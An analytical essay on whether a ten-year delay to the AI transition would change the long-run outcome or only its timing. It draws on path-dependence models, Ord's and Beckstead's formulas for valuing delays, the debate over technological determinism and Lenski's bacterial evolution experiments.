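# Path dependence and whether a delayed AI transition reaches the same destination

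## What a delay can change

The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, research and decision support that people do now. Some people want to delay it. In one plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task, from 2030 to 2040. If the plan works, what will be different in 2100 besides the date when superintelligence arrived?

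A ten-year delay to the AI transition might change little besides the timing, so that the world of 2100 looks the way the world of 2090 would have looked without the delay. Or the extra decade might change which country leads, which machines people build and which laws are in force when the machines arrive, and these changes might lead to a different outcome. Economists and political scientists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the events along the way or on their order.

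As of December 2026, the question is a practical one. Anthropic says its AI model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, as Scientific American reported. In November, an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Anthropic has taken modest steps so far. It put off pretraining its next model by at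 least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The case for a six-week delay, like the case for a much longer ten-year one, rests on the idea that more time can lead to a better result.

### Pure delay, redraw and changed odds

The six faces of a die can represent six ways the AI transition could turn out, worth 1 to 6 in any unit.

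In a pure delay, everything happens as it would have, only later. If a die has already landed under a cup, waiting ten years to lift the cup changes only when everybody learns the number. Such a delay can still matter, because people go without the benefits in the meantime and also escape the harms. The philosopher Toby Ord has formulas for what such a shift in time is worth.

Now suppose that waiting means picking the die up and rolling it again. Call this a redraw, meaning a new outcome drawn from the same set of possible outcomes with the same probabilities. The new roll differs from the old one five times out of six, and the average gap between the two rolls is nearly two points. A redraw therefore tends to change history a lot, but the new roll is equally likely to be higher or lower, with probability 5/12 each. The expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities,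 is 3.5 with or without the redraw. Someone who knew only that a delay would redraw the outcome would therefore have no reason to want or fear the delay.

Somebody might instead use the ten years to file the die so that 6 comes up a quarter of the time and 1 only one time in twelve. The expected value then rises to about 3.92. Filing it the other way lowers the expected value to about 3.08. In either case, the delay changes the odds, making some outcomes predictably more likely and others less.

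Rerolling the same die gains nothing on average if nobody can predict the first roll. But if researchers have good evidence that the present course ends in a 2, a reroll gains them 1.5 points on average. This exception matters for any emergency pause.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The paper rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If so, developers can reduce the risk, but a longer delay wouldn't necessarily reduce it, since they could spend the time badly.

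### Why a different history may be worth the same

Strictly speaking, a delay always changes more than timing. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds, which is enough to change which sperm fertilizes which egg that day, and so which children exist. Ten more years without superintelligence would do the same on a vast scale. By 2100, nearly everybody under about seventy would be someone who would not otherwise have existed, and different people do different things. The idea of a pure delay therefore makes sense only for broad outcomes, where the same kind of government and the same distribution of wealth and power arrive ten years late.

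Greaves shows that these small differences don't all cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability, the running total is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps: about 8 units after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The *expected* difference stays at zero, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads by accident to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does, and a reasonable person gives the two equal credence. This is the redraw again, now with a reason to think the odds are equal.

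But the reasoning works because nothing favors one story over the other, and a ten-year delay of AI is hardly like that. Greaves sets apart a harder kind of case, "complex cluelessness", in which there are reasons to think the unforeseen effects of an act will tend to be better, different reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. The example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Delay looks much more like the bednets than like the old lady. It gives safety researchers more time, and it may also let a different country take the lead, and those two considerations are not mirror images that a person can simply cross off against each other. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's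 line between the simple and the complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the redraw is less innocent than it looks.)

Derek Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* measures changes in the odds by a "probability shift", which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each outcome that matters. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle may well change which card comes up, but it gives a shift of zero, because every card is as likely as before. A redraw also gives a shift of zero. The filed die gives a shift of 1/12 whichever way it was filed, so the measure doesn't show whether a change in the odds was an improvement.

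Shiller argues that if genuinely random events are common enough, routine acts produce only tiny shifts in anything of social or moral importance, because so many random events follow them. A decade of restraint by two governments is not a routine act, so the thesis doesn't directly apply. But it suggests that anyone who thinks a delay changes the odds needs to identify a mechanism that preserves the delay's effect through later random events.

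### Path dependence and its relatives

Railway gauge is the textbook example of path dependence. Douglas Puffert recounts that more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson adopted it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since favored a broader gauge.

Increasing returns means that a thing becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, like a messaging app that is worth installing because one's friends already use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a well-known model of how this leads one option to dominate. Lock-in is a state in which one outcome has become very likely to last and the alternatives very difficult or unlikely. For example, no driver can switch to the other side of the road alone. Hysteresis is when an effect persists after its cause has gone, like a café that closes during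 roadworks and stays closed when the road reopens.

In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page distinguishes two ways a process can depend on its history. A process is *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but the reverse doesn't hold, so Page warns against the common mistake of inferring that history decided where a process ended up because it affected the steps along the way. His example is the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained population in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, and on whether farmers, trappers or gold-seekers went first. But even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill, people would eventually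 have moved from Ohio to California.

Page models path dependence with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown. In the Polya process, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. Early luck compounds because each draw makes its color more likely next time. If the first ball is maroon, the chance that the second is also maroon rises to two in three. After many draws the proportions settle, but they can do so at any value, such as 80 percent maroon in one run and 63 percent in another. In the Balancing Process, the added ball is of the opposite color. Early draws still affect the next ones, but every run approaches an equal split.

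A delay that disturbed only the first few draws would leave a permanent trace in a Polya world but no lasting one in a balancing world. The permanent change need not be for better or worse. If a fresh Polya urn were started ten years later, the final share of maroon would almost certainly be different, but its expected value would still be one half. To change the odds, somebody has to add a ball. One extra maroon ball before the first draw raises the expected final share from one half to two thirds. The same ball, added when the urn already holds fifty of each color, raises it to 50.5 percent. If AI development is anything like this, what people do with a delay matters far more before the proportions have begun to settle than after.

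Increasing returns alone don't settle whether a process's outcome depends on its path. In another of Page's urns, drawing either color makes that color likelier next time, but a brown draw adds an ever larger batch of brown balls, whereas a maroon draw adds only one ball of each color. Brown takes over in every run, even though both colors have increasing returns.

The Ergodic Theorem applies to processes with a finite number of possible states, in which the next step depends only on the present state. If the rules for moving between states never change, and it is possible (however unlikely) to get from any state to any other, then the process has exactly one long-run distribution, whatever its early history. So anybody who thinks the date of the AI transition matters forever has to say which assumption fails. Perhaps there are states that nobody can leave, or events that change the rules.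 It is easier to argue that the date will still matter in 2100. Page notes that convergence can take so long that the equilibrium becomes a meaningless prediction, and seventy years may be too few for the effects of a delay to fade.

### What it takes to matter in the far future

Philosophers who think about much longer spans than seventy years face a similar objection, that given enough time the effects of anything people do now will "wash out". William MacAskill replies to it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and lists three conditions an effect must meet to avoid washing out: it could easily have gone otherwise; it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilization's whole lifetime; and its direction is predictable, in the sense that knowing about it should change how good one expects the future to be.

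The first two conditions draw on *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), in which a feature of the world is worth its average value per unit of time multiplied by how long it lasts. This explains the interest in persistence, since a feature worth 1 unit a year for a million years has ten times the total value of one worth 1,000 units a year for a century.

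MacAskill argues that an outcome could last that long even though history so far has been in constant flux. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in a single slot. Technology could also remove some of the sources of flux, such as the deaths of rulers.

The case for delay is weaker on direction, meaning whether its lasting effects would make the future better or worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that MacAskill argues well for path-dependent, persistent effects, but finds no evidence that they predictably influence the expected value of the future. "No evidence" seems too strong. The Forethought essay argues, for instance, that the people likely to become global dictators are more prone than the average person to sadism and psychopathy, which would make a global dictatorship predictably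 bad. But the criticism has some force against delay, because waiting ten years does not in itself predictably make the future better or worse. Advocates of delay would have to show that it makes a dictatorship, or some other lasting outcome known to be good or bad, more or less likely. Otherwise, even if its effects lasted a million years, we would have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad.

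People who disagree about delaying the AI transition often disagree first about whether its destination is fixed. Some think the demands of the technology and the pressure of competition will bring every developer to much the same place, so any delay changes only the date. Others think the destination depends on who leads, what they build first and which institutions exist when the transition comes. On this second view, a delay could improve the odds of a good outcome, worsen them or leave them unchanged, so its supporters still have to work out which effect a particular delay would have.

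## Shifting the trajectory or altering it: how to value a delay

Philosophers have developed a method for valuing delays to technological progress in general, rather than to AI in particular. They plot the value of the world at each moment as a curve over time, called its trajectory. A pure delay shifts the curve to the right, while a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the world is, alters the curve's height or shape.

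### From astronomical waste to trajectory changes

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk that humanity never settles space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, "priority number one, two, three and four" is therefore to reduce existential risks,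 which threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to drastically and permanently ruin its potential.

Bostrom's sum covers when the good future begins and whether it begins at all, but not how good it is. In his philosophy doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) distinguished "speeding up development", in which the world moves along the same trajectory faster, from trajectory changes. Thomas Edison mostly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it has been hard to change since. Beckstead connects trajectory changes with path dependence, but is interested in effects that last much longer than the social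 scientists' usual examples.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, used the distinction to correct Bostrom. Bostrom had shown that preventing a catastrophe matters more than speeding up progress, but not that it matters more than every other trajectory change. Better social norms that made the whole future a millionth better would matter far less than preventing extinction, but might be far easier to bring about. In a reply printed under Beckstead's post, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible track over time. If so, survival is nearly all that matters, because small early differences disappear, as they do in Page's balancing urn.

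*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, has a formula that keeps the two kinds of effect apart. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ changes the expected value of the future by

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The term before the plus sign is the value of the change in risk, and the term after it is the value of the change in how good a surviving world is. Suppose a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make the future 5 percent worse through authoritarian control. The lower risk adds 1 percent of K and the worse future subtracts 5 percent, so the world government would be a net loss. Delaying AI could also reduce risk while making the surviving world worse.

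### The area under the curve

Beckstead thinks of a trajectory as a whole collection of graphs, for wealth, technology, happiness and so on. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, keeps only one graph, with the value of the world per year on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is then the total value of the future. Four symbols are enough for the results:

- v₀ is the value of a year now.
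- vτ is the value of a year at the end of humanity's future.
- v̄ is the average value of a year from now to the end.
- τ is the number of years left.

Suppose that everything happens slightly earlier than it would have, by an amount of time δt. Ord calls this an advancement. To find its value, cut the area under the original curve into a thin slice A, covering the first δt years, and a large remainder B. Then add a thin slice C for the δt years just after the end, as they would have gone if humanity had lasted a little longer. Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, the world skips A. If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the Sun burns out, humanity has time for C as well, and the future is worth B + C. The change is therefore C − A. Each thin slice is roughly a rectangle, so the value of the advancement is about

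(vτ − v₀) × δt.

The end date might also move. If some future invention would destroy humanity soon after its discovery, faster progress would bring that date forward too. Humanity would then skip A and never get C, so the change is about −v₀ × δt. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

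A delay reverses the signs. If the end date is fixed, a delay of δt adds years like the present and removes as many years from the end, for a net loss of (vτ − v₀) × δt. If the end date is also delayed by δt, the world gets the extra years without losing any later ones, and gains v₀ × δt. A pure delay can therefore be slightly beneficial if life at present has positive value.

Ord considers both kinds of ending plausible. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come on the same date regardless of our progress, while nuclear war, exhausted resources or accumulated bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress came sooner. Ord doesn't try to say which kind is more likely, but even a small chance that the end date is fixed can make a delay harmful on average. If p is that chance, the expected loss from a one-year delay is p × vτ − v₀, where vτ is the value of the final year and v₀ is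 the value of the present one. When the final year is ten times as good as the present one, the delay does harm on average as soon as p exceeds 10 percent. Anyone who expects a far better future therefore needs to be nearly sure that the end date would move before counting a pure delay as a benefit.

### Why a permanent shift has a limited value

A one-year delay leaves the world a year behind forever, but the total loss doesn't grow with the length of the future. In any given year, the world is only as good as it would have been the year before, so it loses one year's improvement. Once the world stops improving, the delay causes no further loss. The yearly losses add up to the total improvement from now to the end, vτ − v₀, whether that improvement takes a century or a billion years.

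Ord contrasts this with changes to the height of the curve. A gain adds a fixed amount δv to the value of every year, so its worth, δv × τ, doubles if the future lasts twice as long. An enhancement multiplies the value of every year by a factor γ. For example, if people adopt slightly better values just before those values are locked in, every later year might be, say, 1 percent better. An enhancement is worth more if the future is longer or better.

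Ord also describes a permanent speed-up, where society does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The opposite is a slow-down, such as a rule that held all progress to 99 percent of its natural pace forever. A ten-year halt to AI research followed by a return to the old pace would instead be a delay. Beckstead's "speeding up development" is a looser term for any earlier arrival, which Ord would usually call an advancement.

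| Change | Value with a fixed end date | Value if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt | (vτ − v₀) × δt | −v₀ × δt |
| Permanent speed-up by a factor γ | (vτ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain of δv | δv × τ | not applicable |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | not applicable |

Exponential growth is an exception. If the value of the world grew by 2 percent a year until the end, a one-year delay would make every later year about 2 percent worse, so it would be about as bad as a permanent 2 percent loss of value. Ord doubts that value can grow this way for very long. Even a civilization spreading through space in all directions would gain resources only in proportion to the cube of time, which is eventually much slower than exponential growth.

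### A worked example

Suppose that a year is worth 1 before the AI transition and 100 after it, and that humanity will end on a fixed date a million years from now. The whole future is then worth about 100 million.

A one-year pure delay replaces a year worth 100 with a year worth 1, so it loses 99. A ten-year delay loses 990. These losses would be the same if humanity had a billion years left.

If the delay also makes the world after the transition permanently 0.1 percent better, perhaps because people had time to write a better law, each year is worth 100.1 instead of 100. The extra 0.1 per year adds up to 100,000 over a million years, about a thousand times the loss from a one-year delay. So a one-year delay would break even if it had about a one in a thousand chance of causing the improvement. A ten-year delay would need a chance of about one in a hundred.

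These have to be *net* chances, since a delay might also make the world worse. If a one-year delay had a 30.1 percent chance of making the future 0.1 percent better and a 30 percent chance of making it 0.1 percent worse, the delay would roughly break even. If both chances were 30 percent, the delay would be a redraw, leaving only the loss of 99.

The same calculation can also count against delay. If a one-year delay had a net chance of one in a hundred of making the world permanently 0.1 percent worse, it would have an expected loss of 1,000 on top of the 99. In this example, the loss from waiting matters much less than whether the delay makes a better or a worse future more likely. But the loss from waiting is also much easier to estimate, because nobody can measure a permanent change of 0.1 percent.

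A permanent slow-down of 1 percent, beginning ten years before the transition, would delay the transition by about five weeks and reduce total value by about 10. The loss is small because nothing in the example improves after the transition, so a slower pace no longer matters. If the slow-down also delayed the end date, humanity's whole history would last 1 percent longer and total value would rise by about a million. But this gain depends on keeping every later century slow, which seems far beyond what any policy now under discussion could achieve.

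### Changes that would have happened anyway

The figure of 100,000 assumes that the improvement would never have happened without the delay. If people would have passed the same law 50 years later anyway, the delay adds only 0.1 a year for 50 years. That is a total of 5, far less than the value of a lost year.

Ord makes the same point about permanent speed-ups. Farming greatly increased the pace of human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. If one group had failed to invent it, another would have soon. Each group therefore produced only an advancement, however much farming itself changed the world. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a contingent speed-up, because it arose only once. Historians still debate whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not started the way it did.

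Someone who defends a delay because it would produce better institutions therefore has to explain why those institutions wouldn't have come later without it. Lock-in is one possible reason. If the AI transition makes permanent the institutions that exist when it arrives, a law that would have passed five years later may never pass. A critic who says that a delay would entrench a bad government must also explain why that government wouldn't have come to power anyway.

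An improvement may also fade. In the example, a 0.1 percent improvement has to last 990 years to make up for a one-year delay, even if the delay is certain to cause the improvement. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) tests the objection that such effects fade over time.

If the improvement had a 0.1 percent chance of disappearing each year, it would last a thousand years on average and be worth about 100 instead of 100,000. A one-year delay would then have to be almost certain to produce it. In Tarsney's models, the case for concentrating on the far future looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but under some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The value of a delay therefore depends a great deal on whether MacAskill is right that AI could make institutions last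 far longer than any have so far.

### Testing the assumptions

Ord's method requires value to add up over time, so that the worth of one century doesn't depend on what happened in another. Beckstead defends this assumption with a story about world leaders who decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. They then learn that, long ago, a vast number of people lived wonderful lives in an unreachable part of the universe. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that protecting the Earth now matters less because the universe already contains so much good.

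Some people think that total value has a ceiling, and that a large, free and happy civilization would be close to it. On this view, a permanent 0.1 percent improvement to such a civilization adds almost nothing, while preventing its extinction still matters enormously. The case for delay would then rest mostly on reducing the risk of catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against relying on such a ceiling, partly because it's hard to believe there is also a limit to how bad things can get. If there isn't, making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could still be worth a great deal.

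The formulas are also for small changes that move everything together. The main difficulty is that a halt to AI research wouldn't stop anything else, even though a ten-year delay is tiny compared with a million years. Doctors would still find treatments, voters would still replace governments, and armies would still buy weapons. The AI transition would then reach a society ten years further along in every other respect. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and treats it as a separate kind of intervention from an advancement. Any real delay to AI is of this kind, so the pure delay is best used to value the waiting itself.

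Waiting can also be dangerous. In a rough calculation, Beckstead assumes that the next stretch of development takes 100 years and carries a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers. Such a war has a 1 percent chance of becoming a major nuclear war, which in turn has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. If getting through this period a year faster cut the chance of war by a hundredth, the risk of extinction would fall by one in a hundred million. Beckstead puts the expected length of the future at ten billion years or more, so this reduction would be worth 100 extra years of civilization.

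By the same reasoning, a one-year delay would lose those 100 years. But in the worked example, where the future is only a million years long, a risk of one in a hundred million means an expected loss of 1, which is trivial compared with the 99 for the lost year. Beckstead also accepts that a similar calculation might show that faster development raises the risk, as people who want to delay AI believe, but thinks the effects on risk are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

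Discounting makes a much larger difference. Many economists value a benefit less simply because it comes later. Ord and Beckstead both refuse to do this. Beckstead borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Somebody leaves broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the earlier injury counts as more than a hundred times worse, though both children are hurt equally badly.

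Even a 1 percent discount rate reverses the result of the worked example. A permanent 0.1 percent improvement is still worth 0.1 a year, but its discounted total, counted from the date of the transition, is only about 10, while the one-year delay still loses about 99. Even a delay that was certain to cause the improvement would no longer be worthwhile, and a certain improvement would have to be about 1 percent to make up for the delay. Ord objects that the case for faster progress then becomes a case for impatience, for getting the good things sooner even if people get less of them overall.

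A steady risk of extinction has the same effect on the calculation, even for someone who isn't impatient. If humanity had a 1 percent chance of dying out each year after the transition, an improvement worth 0.1 a year would again have an expected value of about 10. So people who expect the world to stay dangerous after the AI transition have less reason to delay it for the sake of better institutions, unless those institutions also make the world safer.

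A delay also does far more harm if we count only people who are alive now. Take someone with 40 years left to live and an AI transition that is ten years away. If the transition goes well, this person has ten years worth 1 each, then 30 years worth 100 each. A ten-year delay changes this to 20 years of each kind, which reduces the total value by about a third. The permanent 0.1 percent improvement is worth only 2 to this person, because it adds 0.1 to each of the 20 years that remain after the transition.

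Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care mainly about those already alive have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that some people will die of old age while they wait. Advanced technology might extend lives enormously, in which case someone who died during the delay would lose far more than 30 good years. Bostrom examined the timing of superintelligence from this point of view in a 2026 paper.

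Suppose the transition has a 60 percent chance of going well and otherwise kills everyone. For the person with 40 years left, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to about 90 percent, while for someone who counts the whole million years equally, an increase of about six in a million is enough.

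## The argument that AI's course is already fixed

Every calculation that favors delay assumes that extra time could change how the AI transition turns out. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, think it couldn't. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. If so, slowing AI down would only postpone the same outcome.

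### From the tech tree to full automation

The argument has four steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and people invent it soon after it becomes possible. Societies therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
2. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, competition defeats any attempt to do without it.
3. AI that fully replaces workers is a technology of this kind. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.
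4. Full automation will therefore come whoever abstains, and the only choice left is whether to hasten it.

Barnett and colleagues also think that full automation would be good, because it would bring great wealth and medical cures, but they give this claim far less space.

They concede that people may delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it. Whether a technology will arrive is therefore a separate question from when it will arrive and from who will control it and under what rules. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence by ten years can still accept that it will eventually arrive.

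### How often people invent the same thing

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a genius makes discoveries that several lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them.

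A list of simultaneous inventions can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person was working on. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* therefore starts from about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, Potter found that someone else had made a serious attempt or described a design that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, at least two people or teams succeeded or came close. Potter had to make some judgment calls about which efforts were independent, such as Thomas Hancock's work on vulcanized rubber, which began only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, cites surveys that found a higher rate, with two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time for almost all of hundreds of significant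 technologies.

Ordinary research has far less duplication. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates from several studies that about 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers report something that another team discovers independently at around the same time. If a scientist drops an idea and there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, which lowers the 20-year figure to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly robust to such losses, but its smaller branches are not.

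Highly capable AI will surely be developed eventually, since so many companies and governments already want it. The evidence therefore favors Barnett and colleagues on whether AI will arrive, but it supports them less strongly on the details. The First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany and its partners, and one study in Clancy's review found that the topics of their papers drifted further apart every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. A delayed AI might likewise have a different design, depending on who builds it and with which chips.

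### Farming, industry and the unused wheel

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and a hereditary nobility, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe. Ord's example of farming is even better. Farming may have been sure to arrive, but different societies invented it independently thousands of years apart.

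The industrial revolution is harder to classify, because it began only once. The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes it less to coal or colonies than to ideas, especially those of the scientific societies in 18th-century Britain, which regularly published useful knowledge. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* draws on Mokyr's work in replying to Mechanize. If Mokyr is right, a Britain with the same coal but a different culture might have industrialized much later. But one case is weak evidence either way, and we can't know how long other countries would have taken alone, because they copied Britain's factories. Clancy describes the same difficulty with scientific discoveries, since the people most capable of rediscovering something usually hear about it before they can do so.

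Drago's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago disputes the idea that technology is equally predestined by listing inventions that people failed to make or use even though they had everything they needed. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although one Maya road ran more than sixty miles. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows without animals. In the second century BC, the ancient Greeks built a complex machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything comparable until at least the 14th century AD.

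A determinist can reply that wheels and clockwork eventually spread everywhere. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, which is a fair objection if "eventually" has no time limit. If the limit is a few decades or even a few centuries, the theory can be tested, and these cases are evidence against it.

New technologies also don't always appear soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a passage by Potter on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Drago argues that people's choices also made AI arrive sooner, such as Google's decision to publish the design of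 the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

### Rerunning evolution in flasks

Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria, whereas historians can't restart the year 1700 to see whether Britain industrializes again. In 1988, Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from the same ancestor, in identical flasks. His laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to restart evolution from that point. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

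All twelve populations evolved to grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. But only one evolved the ability to eat citrate, by about generation 31,500, and that population then became much denser.

In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski considered two explanations. The bacteria may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which should be as likely to appear in reruns from early samples as in reruns from late ones. Or earlier mutations may have made the innovation more likely, in which case only reruns from later samples should have much chance of success.

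In one set of reruns, four of 72 cultures evolved citrate use, and all four came from late samples. The researchers found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that some change by about generation 20,000 had made citrate use much more likely to evolve later. In 2012, Blount, Lenski and colleagues traced the final step to a duplicated stretch of DNA that switched on a citrate transporter when oxygen was present.

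In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only, or nearly the only, food. They isolated 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, the earliest after 12 generations. With little else to eat, the bacteria almost routinely evolved an ability that had taken one of Lenski's populations some 31,500 generations.

The 2008 reruns show that populations can reach different outcomes even when they start identical and face the same pressures. The 2016 experiment suggests that strong, direct pressure makes an innovation far less dependent on history, which fits Clancy's evidence about important ideas. The experiment also supports the claim that AI will arrive, because developers are trying to build it and stand to earn a great deal if they succeed.

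Neither experiment can tell us how often human societies would diverge. Bacteria in separate flasks can't copy one another, whereas companies and countries do so constantly, and that pushes them toward the same technology. On the other hand, bacteria can't foresee an innovation and agree to put it off. (Experiments on the popularity of songs come closer to human choices.)

### Can anyone resist a decisive technology?

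People seem to have chosen to restrain nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had substitutes such as coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Other attempts at control failed too. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years.

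Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would take many decades to deliver a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint shows little. That's a reasonable point about forgoing a technology forever, but a generation is much longer than the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*.

Drago objects that the theory can't be disproved, because if people do forgo a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that the technology wasn't decisive. Solar power is a more telling example. It was once too expensive to compete with coal, and it became competitive partly because governments subsidized it for years. So whether a dangerous technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people decided to develop earlier.

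Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, hopes that AI that helps workers instead of replacing them can become a similar substitute. More users would bring more experience and lower costs. Workers are strong customers for such tools while they still earn wages, but if automation took their jobs first, the market might disappear. Delaying full automation could therefore lead to a different economy if companies used the time to build these tools.

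But Drago's case relied partly on how clumsy autonomous AI agents were in 2025. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so step three of Mechanize's argument looks stronger now than when its founders wrote it.

A bigger problem is that the phrase "whoever abstains" treats one team abstaining the same as many. Suppose twenty teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of making a breakthrough this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. If one team quits, that chance falls only to 86 percent, but if eighteen quit, it falls to 19 percent.

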